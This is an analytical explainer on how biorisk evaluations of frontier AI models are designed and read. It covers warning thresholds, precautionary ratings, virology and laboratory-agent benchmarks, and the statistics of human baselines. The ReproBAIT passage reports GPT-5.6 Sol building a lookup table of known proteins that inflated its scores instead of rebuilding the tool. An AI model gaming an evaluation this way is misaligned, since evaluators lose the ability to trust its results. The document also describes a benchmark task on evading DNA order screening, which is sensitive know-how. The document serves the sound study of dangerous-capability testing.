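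Of the three thresholds, this is the one where a small change would matter most. At 0.5, both GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 would have crossed it, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained why 0.6 is more meaningful than 0.5. Scores have also levelled off, with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra getting 0.528, 0.529 and 0.528. This may be because random error in laboratory measurements limits how well anyone can predict them. If that limit is below 0.6, no model will cross the threshold, however dangerous it becomes. OpenAI could address this worry by publishing the best score that any method has achieved on the same data.

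The 30% threshold for protein binding is lower than it looks, because the test counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. OpenAI chose 30% on the grounds that biological projects have many steps and errors compound, so a big change is most likely once the success rate at each step is fairly high. But if the problems were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on only 8.5% of attempts would reach 30% (1 − 0.915⁴ ≈ 0.30). Under the same assumptions, Sol's score of 7.6% corresponds to a success rate of about 2% per attempt.

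The same arithmetic shows why the test must not reveal to the model how many of the five candidate proteins are correct. If it revealed that exactly one was, a model guessing at random would be right at least once in four attempts 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), nearly double the threshold. The software label that revealed this number to some interim models was therefore a serious flaw.

In the DNA test, the model competes with a free design program, and OpenAI set the warning threshold at a 90% win rate. The program is simple and anyone can use it, so a model that only matches it gives an expert little that is new. Sol won 13.7% of the time, far below even the 50% that would mean parity with the program. Of the three results, this one depends least on where the threshold was set, although other computer models judged which design was better and no laboratory checked them.

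That weakness was one reason OpenAI retired the DNA test in September, along with the protein-binding test. It added three new tests based on unpublished laboratory data and surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the bars. On the protein-function task, for instance, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 against a bar of 0.60. For one of the new tests, in which the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, OpenAI also used a statistical baseline built from past mutations, so readers can compare the bar with something other than expert opinion.

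Surveying experts is a reasonable way to start when nobody has ever observed the event. But OpenAI doesn't publish what it asked or how far the answers differed. Suppose the 20 experts' answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their average would then have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a second panel of 20 might easily have suggested 25% or 35% instead of 30%. That wouldn't have changed the verdict on Sol. The bigger uncertainty is whether experts can know at all what score on a proxy task would indicate that a model could make a new weapon feasible.

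The bars also leave out some of the evidence about experts. OpenAI's July card summarises SecureBio's conclusion that GPT-5.6 could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though the model's judgement had important limitations. This finding is closer to the Critical threat model than a ranking of virus shells is, though such uplift isn't the same as enabling a new pandemic agent. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave SecureBio's conclusion.

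### A test with no bar

OpenAI has no indicative threshold yet for "what would constitute concerning uplift" (quoted in Turner) in the simulated laboratory test in November's GPT-6.2 card. Saying so is more candid than inventing a number, but without a threshold, no result on the test could have counted as a warning under the company's own procedure.

The gap matters because the Critical threshold has two halves. The first is about helping an expert develop something new, and all four tests with bars in September's card concern prediction or design of that kind. The second is about a model completing the production of a threat without human intervention. The simulated laboratory comes much closer to this, because the model worked without further steering once a run had started.

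OpenAI could now look at GPT-6.2 Astra's result and set the threshold just above it. It might have good reasons for choosing that number, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it did. OpenAI's policy describes indicative thresholds as levels set in advance, and publishing this one before testing the next model would let readers check that it was.

### Ruling out and ruling in

A low score can be more informative than a high one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could really help a novice make a weapon. Suppose also that a model with that ability would pass a written test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time because book knowledge is enough to answer most of the questions. A fail should lower the reader's estimate from 30% to about 5%, while a pass should raise it only to about 40%.

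If poor elicitation meant that a dangerous model passed the test only 70% of the time, a failure would still leave a 24% chance that the model was dangerous, not much lower than the reader's initial estimate.

A developer needs a low threshold to rule an ability out, because only a very weak score shows that the model would be useless to a novice, and a high threshold to rule it in. OpenAI sets a single threshold for each test, and the 80th percentile of experts is too high for ruling an ability out. Sol failed the test on published procedures but did about as well as a typical PhD scientist, so its failure doesn't show that a novice would get nothing from it. Two thresholds, with scores between them reported as inconclusive, would describe the evidence better.

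In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic had been able to show that earlier models fell clearly short of the threshold, but it could not show this for Opus 4, partly because of a trial in which people used the model to plan how to acquire a weapon.

OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it argued that earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together take a model across that threshold.

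The test results from that time were mixed. All the models that OpenAI compared beat the average human score in virology and the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge, but none reached the expert consensus on tacit knowledge or published procedures. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that didn't refuse. They saw substantial potential for it to help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. But they thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even someone with some experience back by months.

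ChatGPT Agent received a High rating despite falling short of the expert consensus on two tests, and GPT-5.6 received the same rating after clearing three of four bars. A High rating is therefore not a summary of a model's scores.

### Is precaution a sound basis for a rating?

The case for precaution depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a missed danger would do 100 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Proof would require large wet-lab trials, and the model would be in public use in the meantime. OpenAI takes the precautionary approach as a general practice, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

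The objection to a precautionary rating is that it is very hard to prove wrong. "We cannot rule it out" is true whether the chance of danger is 5% or 95%. Bad testing may even make the statement easier to defend, since a company with weak tests can rule out less. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer also has less reason to pay for the trial that would settle the question. OpenAI wrote in both July and September 2026 that wet-lab studies "may ultimately change this conclusion", but it didn't say what result would do so, more than a year after the first High rating.

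Precaution is only part of the problem, because the policy also doesn't say how many novices a model must help to cross the High threshold. If 5% of novices in a large trial completed a harmless stand-in task with the model and 1% did so without it, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. A developer could fix this without giving up precaution by applying the safeguards now, giving a rough probability that the model has the ability, and naming a trial result that would make it lower the rating.

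A rating can also move from precaution to a firm finding. In 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, and its September card then rated GPT-6 Astra as having reached that level. Such capabilities are easier to confirm in cybersecurity than in biology, because testers can run an attack in a closed computer system and see whether it works, but nobody can ethically do the equivalent with a pathogen.

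Readers should also check whether a developer is equally cautious at both thresholds. OpenAI treats doubt as a reason to apply the High rating, but it concluded that its models did not need the Critical rating because they fell short of certain bars, some of which it calls preliminary. A High rating requires safeguards that OpenAI already has, while its policy says that Critical capability means halting further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. That may justify asking for more evidence before applying the Critical rating. But the possible harm is also greater at Critical, where OpenAI's policy mentions millions of deaths, so the case for precaution is not obviously weaker.

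### Harder tests after every pass

A related complaint is that no test result ever seems to be enough. When models did well on biology exams, sceptics replied that anyone could look up the answers. Testers then wrote questions that a web search couldn't answer, followed by troubleshooting questions, because knowing facts isn't enough to get an experiment to work. Models now beat experts on many of those as well, and sceptics reply that a novice might not know what to ask or how to carry out the advice. People take low scores as reassuring but respond to high ones with a harder test. If AI improves quickly, a dangerous model could pass every available test while people are still arguing about what the next one should be.

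The sceptics were often right about the tests. A multiple-choice exam is weak evidence of whether someone can grow a virus, and restricting models on that basis alone would have been a mistake. Some replacements also correct plain faults, as with OpenAI's two retired design tests. OpenAI at least reported GPT-6 Astra's scores on those tests one last time, so readers could see that it hadn't dropped them to hide a pass.

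Another answer is that the demand for harder tests did not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from acting in 2025. Both applied burdensome safeguards before anyone had shown that a novice could succeed. This answer is weaker for the Critical threshold, where neither company has yet acted on doubt alone.

People who make this complaint tend to want developers to work backwards from a test that would convince nearly everyone. One proposal is a randomised trial in which novices get a budget, a secure laboratory and several months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI model and half with only the internet. If only the AI group did well, the result would be very hard to dismiss, but if both groups did well, it would be alarming without showing that AI was the cause. Someone would still have to decide beforehand whether a 5% success rate was enough to act on or whether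 it would take 50%.

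## Checking what the questions and computer tasks measure

A carefully chosen threshold means little if the test measures the wrong skill. Common tests range from exam questions, which are very different from laboratory work, to computer projects that take an agent hours. For each test, a reviewer needs to know what the model has to do, how points are awarded and which parts of the real job the test leaves out.

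### Exam questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests that eight AI companies reported and thought that many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. They suggest that this is because WMDP was meant mainly to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, and a list of facts is enough for that.

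LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant in biology. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences, and FutureHouse did not design it to measure dangerous abilities. For one part, ProtocolQA, FutureHouse introduced errors into published laboratory procedures and asked what had gone wrong. Ho and Berg doubt that these invented errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. ProtocolQA also doesn't test whether a model can help a novice who has the right instructions but lacks the manual skill to carry them out.

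OpenAI adapted ProtocolQA to create the test of published procedures on which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fell short of the company's threshold. OpenAI removed the answer options, so models have to answer in their own words, which seems to make the test much harder. Ho and Berg already considered LAB-Bench largely saturated in June 2025, but GPT-6 Astra scored only 41% on OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still included the open-ended version at the end of October.

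### Troubleshooting questions

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that exam questions miss a major part of laboratory work, which is finding out why an experiment failed. The evidence is often an ambiguous image, and interpreting it takes tacit knowledge. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure this skill.

VCT has 322 questions on practical matters such as isolating viruses, growing cells and diagnosing failed experiments. SecureBio chose methods useful for both legitimate research and harm, but left out openly hazardous material. A separate test in the same style, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers the viruses that experts consider most open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 65% on that test and 52% on VCT, so leaving out the hazardous material doesn't seem to have inflated its VCT score, although the two tests may differ in difficulty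 for other reasons.

Many VCT questions include an image, and some developers skip those. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 questions in the full test, perhaps because Beam's developers used a different version, and 172 of them require images. The developers tested the model only on the other 107. They state this clearly, and readers should look for the same statement in other reports, because a text-only score doesn't show whether a model can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment.

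Scores on the test have risen quickly. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the average for expert virologists, when SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the test in 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached about 61%. But each question includes a specialist's description of the problem, whereas a novice would have to notice that something was wrong, work out which details mattered and then carry out the advice by hand.

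In OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, the model gives short written answers about unpublished procedures in which scientists planted realistic mistakes. An attacker can't look up the correct versions, so one of the objections to ProtocolQA doesn't apply. GPT-5.6 scored higher on the unpublished procedures than on the published ones, even though the experts found the unpublished ones harder. This is some evidence that models don't only recall what they have read.

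A planted mistake is still simpler than a real one, because the question writer knows the cause. A mistake in a laboratory may have several possible causes, and the results may contradict one another. OpenAI built BioBasicsBench, its set of 100 tasks on raw laboratory data, partly because tests that use figures from scientific papers may miss this ambiguity.

### How the answer format changes a score

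VCT comes in two formats. In the single-answer format, the model picks one option. In the format that SecureBio recommends, it must select all the true statements and no false ones from a list of four to ten. In OpenAI's card, o1 and o3 both scored 59% in the single-answer format. Reed and colleagues point out that when SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The two versions had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

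Part of the difference comes from guessing. The table assumes that a model with no knowledge picks one option at random in the single-answer format and has a 50% chance of getting each statement right in the other format.

| Options or statements | Chance of guessing the single answer | Chance of guessing every true statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 17% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

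A model that could answer 45% of single-answer questions correctly without guessing, and picked at random from four options on the rest, would score about 59% (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25). Guessing adds very little to the score in the other format.

The all-or-nothing scoring also magnifies small differences in knowledge. Suppose every question had six statements and a model judged each one independently. A model that judged 84% of the statements correctly would score 35% (0.84⁶), and one that judged 87% correctly would score 43%. That 8-point difference is nearly the whole gap between o1 and o3. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% would correspond to judging 92% of the statements correctly.

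VCT gives no credit for advice that is right on five points out of six. Whether such strict scoring is realistic depends on the experiment, since that advice might be enough to rescue one experiment and might ruin another. Readers can't judge this from the score, but they can avoid comparing scores from different formats.

### Shortcuts in the wording

A model can also gain points from patterns in how people write questions. True statements might tend to be longer and more cautious than false ones, for example, because the writer took care to make them accurate. SecureBio describes its updated test, VCT-v2, as "more shortcut-resistant".

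GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original test and VCT-v2. If it had relied heavily on shortcuts in the original, its score should have fallen, so the result is mildly reassuring. But the new version could be easier in other ways or contain shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

Testers can look for shortcuts more directly by showing a model the statements without the question. With six statements, a model guessing at random would get about 1.6% of questions right. A much higher score would mean either that the wording gives away the answers or that a knowledgeable reader can judge the statements without the question. An evaluator could publish that score without revealing the questions.

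### Writing instructions for a laboratory robot

In agent tests, a model has to produce something that works. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three such tasks, which correspond to steps on a possible route to obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence. In one, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer one. In another, it tries to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. In the third, it writes a script for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA.

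A program grades each submission against fixed criteria and gives partial credit. For the robot script, the criteria include whether the code runs, whether the amounts are right and whether the robot keeps the mixture at the right temperature for long enough. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.73 on this task, but that average doesn't measure the share of its scripts that would have worked. If every script met three of four equally weighted criteria, the average would be 0.75, but possibly none of the scripts would produce the right DNA.

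Scores can also be too low. SecureBio judged GPT-5.5's biological reasoning to be strong, but the model sometimes made simple errors such as submitting a script with the wrong indentation. A user who could program would fix that in seconds.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks in all ten runs of the robot task, so the best models have little room left to improve on it. Models did worst on the task about suppliers' checks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a published method to follow. They think the benchmark's main limitation is that an agent can do most of the work by writing code. A biologist would often use a ready-made design program instead, so the tasks partly measure programming skill.

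Liu and colleagues also took the unusual step of testing a model's scripts on a real robot. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a leading model at the time, and a commercial kit for joining DNA. A person gave the model the kit's instructions, webcam photographs of the robot's work surface, the locations of the materials and the DNA concentrations. The model calculated the amounts and wrote the script. If an error stopped the script from loading, the person sent back the exact error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem in one attempt. The person didn't otherwise change the script. The robot joined the DNA correctly in all three experiments, and sequencing confirmed this.

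The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suspect that in the simulated version it didn't always check its work with the simulator it had access to. In the laboratory, a person kept sending errors back to the model until the script loaded. This small amount of help, which required no biological insight, may have made the model considerably more reliable.

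Three experiments are a small sample. At 95% confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37% (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The procedure was also easy to get right, because the DNA to be inserted was the kit's positive control, a sample that should work if the user follows the instructions. People set up the robot and tested the product. The experiments are good evidence that a model's script can work outside a simulator, but they cover one routine step with harmless material.

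### Rebuilding biological AI tools

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild AI tools that biologists use for design. Some developers withhold a tool's code to prevent misuse, but this gives less protection if an agent can recreate the tool from its published description. Each agent received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. It had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access.

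The researchers measured "reproduction fidelity", which is the rebuilt tool's score as a percentage of the original's score on the same measure. If the original scored 50 and the copy scored 45, fidelity would be 90%. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure, which can mislead in a different way for each of the three tools in the study.

The simplest tool designs small molecules. All four agents matched it, with average fidelities between 99% and 102%. But the measure was the share of molecules that were chemically valid, which doesn't show whether any would have a useful biological effect.

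ProteinMPNN, a widely used program, proposes a sequence of amino acids for a protein of a given shape. When given the full paper, Claude Opus 5 built versions that averaged 109.5%, where 100% matches the original program. Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't conclude that it built a better tool, because the agent was optimising for this one measure and the original's developers were not. The agents may also have remembered parts of the program, which has been public since 2022. A model that read the transcripts flagged possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN, compared with seven of 48 for the other two tools.

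RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools, generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol's fidelity scores averaged about 100%, but it had made a lookup table of known proteins instead of rebuilding the tool, and between 86% and 98% of its structures were nearly identical to entries in a public database. Claude Opus 5 did train a model, and its best attempt scored 60%. But almost all the structures from that attempt lacked a folding pattern found in 98 of the original tool's 100 structures, which may have made it easier for them to pass. The researchers counted no attempt as a clear success, although Sol would have appeared to solve the task if judged by its fidelity scores alone.

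The low scores on RFdiffusion3 are ambiguous too. The original developers' training code scored 0% when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same hardware. The agents may have lacked the ability, or the time limit may have made the task impossible, so their failure is weak evidence that they couldn't do it with more computing time.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio reports scores from 77.9% to 106.6% across ReproBAIT's tasks. To interpret that range, a reader would need to know how the agent got each score and whether the evaluators checked for lookup tables. According to the description Turner quotes, OpenAI's newer EUREKA-Bench moves from rebuilding known methods to inventing new ones. It grades the accuracy of a method's predictions separately from the method's novelty, which should make copying easier to spot.

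### Saturation

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, shows how much information a test loses as it becomes saturated. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%.

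The information that a question provides about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's probability of answering correctly and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a question that the model answers correctly half the time, P × (1 − P) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For one that it answers correctly 98% of the time, it is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, or about a thirteenth as much. Almost any capable model will get the easier question right, so the answer barely helps to tell them apart. If all the questions on a 322-question test became that easy, the test would provide about as much information as 25 questions that the model answers correctly half the time. Questions that a model almost never gets right are just as uninformative.

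*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies item response theory to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, answered by 192 models, and finds that 1–3% of the questions are enough to predict a model's performance. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), finds that many tasks no longer provide useful information. Some still distinguish between models, though, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

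An overall average can hide gains of this kind. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. An old model and a new one both get 98% of the easy questions right, but the new one gets 50% of the hard questions right, up from 10%. The total score rises only from about 80% to 88%, although the new model solves five times as many hard questions. If the hard questions are the ones that matter for risk, the developer should report scores on them separately.

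The method could also help test OpenAI's suggestion that TroubleshootingBench may be saturated at a score of 48%. If the remaining questions were sound but hard, stronger models should answer them correctly more often than weaker ones. If they were flawed, stronger models would do little or no better, and the questions' discrimination would be close to zero.

Item response theory can't establish construct validity. It estimates whatever ability makes a model good at those questions, which could include skill at taking tests. RAND's link between hard tasks and real-world risk also comes from a theory about which tasks matter.

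### From single steps to a whole project

Most tests cover a single step, but an attacker would have to complete every step. If a project has ten steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. At 90% per step, it is about 35%. A model that raised the success rate at each step from 50% to 90% would therefore make the whole project more than 300 times as likely to succeed. This is one reason a steady rise in benchmark scores could accompany a sudden rise in risk.

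The same arithmetic could make a mediocre score look more reassuring than it is, because people who fail at a step can often try again. The table shows the chance of completing ten steps with one attempt per step and with up to three attempts per step.

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt per step | Up to three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 70% | 3% | 76% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |

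Retries help this much only if the person can tell that a step has failed, has enough time and materials to repeat it, and does something different the next time. The robot experiments met these conditions, since each error message identified a fault and writing a new script took almost no time or materials. Many laboratory failures are less obvious. Someone who discovered mistakes only at the end of the ten steps would have to start again each time. With a 50% chance of success at each step, they would need about 700 full attempts for an even chance of succeeding once. Further attempts are also less useful if a model repeats the same wrong advice.

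Success at different steps is unlikely to be independent. If half of all novices succeed at each step 90% of the time and the other half only 10%, the average success rate per step is still 50%, but about 17% of novices would complete all ten steps without any retries, rather than 0.1%. Estimating the risk from a whole project therefore requires evidence on how the same people do across several steps, rather than multiplying average benchmark scores. A single step that the model can't help with may also matter more than all the others.

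### How much weight the tests deserve

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, object that many evaluations concentrate on access to information, which is only an early step towards an attack. Someone would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skills. They found no empirical study of how better access to information affects the later steps, and called for analysis of all the steps and for tests closer to real conditions. They also concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but that conclusion rested on systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and is out of date as a guide to what models can do now. The objection about missing steps still applies however good the models are, even if they score higher on the VCT.

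Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it covers tacit knowledge relevant to working with viruses. They still regard a high score as highly ambiguous, because no written test measures manual skill and the tests they reviewed barely covered access to a well-equipped laboratory. But they don't treat these gaps as proof of safety, since virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than the other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make a weapon, but that Anthropic was still largely right to apply its ASL-3 safeguards.

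SecureBio accepts much of this criticism but replies that evidence forms a hierarchy, with theoretical arguments at the bottom, followed by benchmarks and other computer-based tests, then laboratory trials with people, and finally real attacks or near misses. It compares benchmarks to test-tube experiments in drug development, which can't replace clinical trials but are far better than reasoning alone. New models appear much faster than anyone can run large trials. In SecureBio's view, people who dismiss benchmarks altogether are asking for a standard of evidence that the field can't meet for every release.

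That is a good argument for running the tests, and both sides agree that a low score can help to rule an ability out. But leading models now beat experts on most of the written tests relevant to novices, so those tests can no longer rule out much for the strongest models. They are still useful for weaker models, and for showing that a new model is at least as able as its predecessor. Ruling abilities out now depends mainly on the harder tests of design and autonomous work. The warning thresholds for those tests are less certain, and a failure may be due to the time limit, as with RFdiffusion3.

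SecureBio also proposes a way to make high scores more informative. Researchers could record where participants in a laboratory trial succeeded or failed with a model's help, then find or write benchmark questions about the same problems. If scores on those questions rose and fell with the participants' success, evaluators could use them to estimate uplift for each new model without running another trial. Showing this relationship would take trials with several models of different ability, because a straight line can fit the results from two models perfectly even if scores and success are unrelated.

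## Checking the human baseline

Readers can't tell how good a model's score is until they know how people did on the same test, who those people were and what conditions they worked under. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which is nearly three times the average virologist's score, though the same percentage would be a mediocre mark in a school exam.

Evaluators, in biology and elsewhere, often leave out the human baseline or the details needed to check it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those gave the time limit.

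### Choosing the comparison group

The right human baseline depends on the claim. Testing whether a model gives novices uplift requires scores from novices who have internet access but not the model. A claim of expert-level knowledge requires a comparison with experts, and a claim that a model can run a whole project requires a comparison with a team that has similar time and equipment.

Results on VCT show how much the choice of baseline matters. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 60 of its questions to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. With the internet but no AI, these novices averaged 5.1%, while experts averaged 22.2%. A developer might present a model's score of 15% as reassuring because it is well below the expert average, but it is also about three times the novice average, so it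 doesn't rule out uplift.

Ten novices answered the VCT questions. They had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, and none had a biology degree. Another 47 participants had science or technical backgrounds, but they did only the coding tasks. Biology students would better match the people described in OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1, and would probably score more than 5% on VCT.

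Comparisons with a team are rarer. The VCT experts could not ask colleagues for help, although the virologist who wrote SecureBio's account of the test remembers asking colleagues constantly as a doctoral student. Suppose five virologists each had an independent 22% chance of knowing an answer, and the group always recognised the right one when somebody proposed it. The group would then score 71% (1 − 0.78⁵), ten points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. Real colleagues have some of the same gaps in their knowledge and sometimes pick the wrong suggestion, so 71% is probably too high, but a model that easily beats one virologist may still not beat a team.

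### Who the experts were

The table describes the experts behind five common baselines. The details of OpenAI's tests come from its GPT-5.6 card and from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI staff.

| Test | Experts | Score | Conditions | Questions each expert answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 36 virologists | Mean 22.1% | 15–30 minutes per question; any resource except AI and colleagues | A subset matched to their expertise |
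| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of wet-lab work | Median 42%, 80th percentile 54% | Not stated | Not stated |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of wet-lab work | 80th percentile 36.4% | Not stated | From a set of 52; number per expert not stated |
| Tacit knowledge | Scientists with PhDs and at least a year of experience; number not stated | Consensus 80% | Not stated | Not stated |
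| ABC-Bench | 12, 13 and 9 biologists on its three tasks | Means 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 | Up to five hours and $200 per task; no AI | Not everyone completed all three tasks |

SecureBio found virologists for the VCT project by email and at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting. It required them to have at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged nearly six years. For the baseline, the experts answered questions they had not seen before, in what they considered their own areas of expertise.

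Liu and colleagues give the fullest account of how they tested human participants. For ABC-Bench, they recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology experience and at least two years of Python programming. They checked CVs, used screenshots from the freelancing site Upwork to make sure nobody was using AI, and compared the submissions with AI-written answers. The experts spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks.

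Even so, Liu and colleagues suspect that their experts could have done better. An expert who used the full five hours earned $40 an hour, less than the $50 that Zhang and colleagues paid novices who could program. The experts also had to write code for jobs that many biologists would do with a ready-made design tool, and they got no feedback between tasks. But Liu and colleagues did correct simple coding errors, such as wrong indentation, before marking the experts' work.

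These details matter because people's performance, like a model's, depends on how it is elicited. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report the time, resources and incentives that participants had, and warns that a poorly elicited group can set the baseline too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI reports none of these for its groups of 19 and 12 experts. A scientist who spent two minutes per question for a flat fee would be a very different comparison from one who spent half an hour hoping for a bonus.

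### What 12 experts can establish

OpenAI's 36.4% threshold on TroubleshootingBench is meant to be the score that 80% of all comparable scientists would fall below. OpenAI estimated it from only 12 scientists, and a different 12 would probably have produced a different threshold.

Statisticians can calculate how far off such an estimate might be without assuming how the scores are distributed. The University of Virginia Library explains the method using medians, and R Documentation's *eqnpar {EnvStats}*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the general formula. Each expert in a random sample has an 80% chance of scoring below the true 80th percentile, so the number who do follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 12 tosses of a biased coin.

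Suppose all 12 experts took the whole test and their scores were ranked from lowest to highest. The range from the seventh score to the top score would contain the true 80th percentile about 91% of the time. It would miss if all 12 experts scored below that percentile, which has a 6.9% chance (0.8¹²), or if fewer than seven did, which has a 1.9% chance.

Widening the range to include the lowest score raises this only to 93%, because there is still a 6.9% chance that the true value is above every expert's score. So with 12 experts, the developer cannot calculate a 95% interval without further assumptions. That would take at least 14 experts. The table shows how larger samples help.

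| Experts | Chance that all score below the true 80th percentile | Range | How often the range covers the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.9% | Sixth-best to best | 91% |
| 19 | 1.4% | Eighth-best to best | 96% |
| 36 | 0.03% | 13th-best to third-best | 97% |

OpenAI hasn't published the 12 individual scores, but an invented set shows how the uncertainty could affect a verdict. Suppose the experts scored 10, 14, 17, 20, 22, 25, 28, 31, 34, 37, 42 and 50%. A standard method puts the 80th percentile at 36.4%, the same as OpenAI's threshold, but the 91% range runs from 28% to 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% would beat 11 of the 12 experts and still be inside that range. A model that scored 33% would officially fail, although the true threshold could easily be below 33%. If OpenAI published the 12 scores anonymously, readers could do this calculation with the real data.

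The open-ended ProtocolQA test has a similar problem, except that here the models fell short of the baseline. With 19 experts, the range for the 80th percentile starts at the eighth-best score, only two places above the median of 42%. If several experts scored just above the median, the true 80th percentile might be in the mid-40s, about level with GPT-6 Astra's 45% after the adjustment for refusals. The best estimate is still 54%, so the model probably did fall short, but the sample is too small to be sure.

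These calculations assume that the experts were a random sample of the scientists OpenAI has in mind. If they were mostly acquaintances of the people who wrote the questions, or people with time to spare, the error could be larger than the formula indicates.

Testing each expert on only a few questions adds another error, which tends to push a high percentile up. If all virologists had the same 22% chance of getting any VCT question right, and each answered ten questions, the 80th percentile of their scores would be 30%, because some would be lucky. OpenAI's VCT threshold of 31% comes from experts who each answered only a subset of the questions, so some of the nine-point gap between the threshold and the average may be luck. The average doesn't have this problem, since good and bad luck cancel out.

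### Mean, percentile or consensus

The same experts can provide several baselines. In the ABC-Bench task on designing pieces of DNA, the 12 experts averaged 0.33 out of 1. Liu and colleagues also report what share of the experts each AI model beat. A model that scored 0.75 beat seven experts, while one that scored 0.76 beat 11, so four experts must have scored about 0.75. The remaining expert must have scored 1, because even a model with a perfect score did not beat that person.

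Those five scores add up to about 4, which is also the total for all 12 experts, since they averaged 0.33. So the other seven must have scored roughly zero.

The median expert therefore scored about zero on this task, while the mean score was 0.33 and the 80th percentile was 0.75. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.71 on the samples it didn't refuse, which is above the median and the mean but below the 80th percentile. Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but on this one a score slightly above zero would have been enough.

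Biologists routinely design DNA fragments, but this task also required code, and some of the experts made programming errors. The seven very low scores may therefore be largely due to the format rather than to an inability to design fragments. No expert scored close to the average of 0.33, so a chart of the individual scores would be far more informative.

A consensus baseline, which uses the experts' most common answer to each question, depends on how many experts the evaluators ask. If each expert independently has a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly, the majority of nine experts will be right 73% of the time, and the majority of 25 will be right 85% of the time. Asking more experts won't correct a misconception they share.

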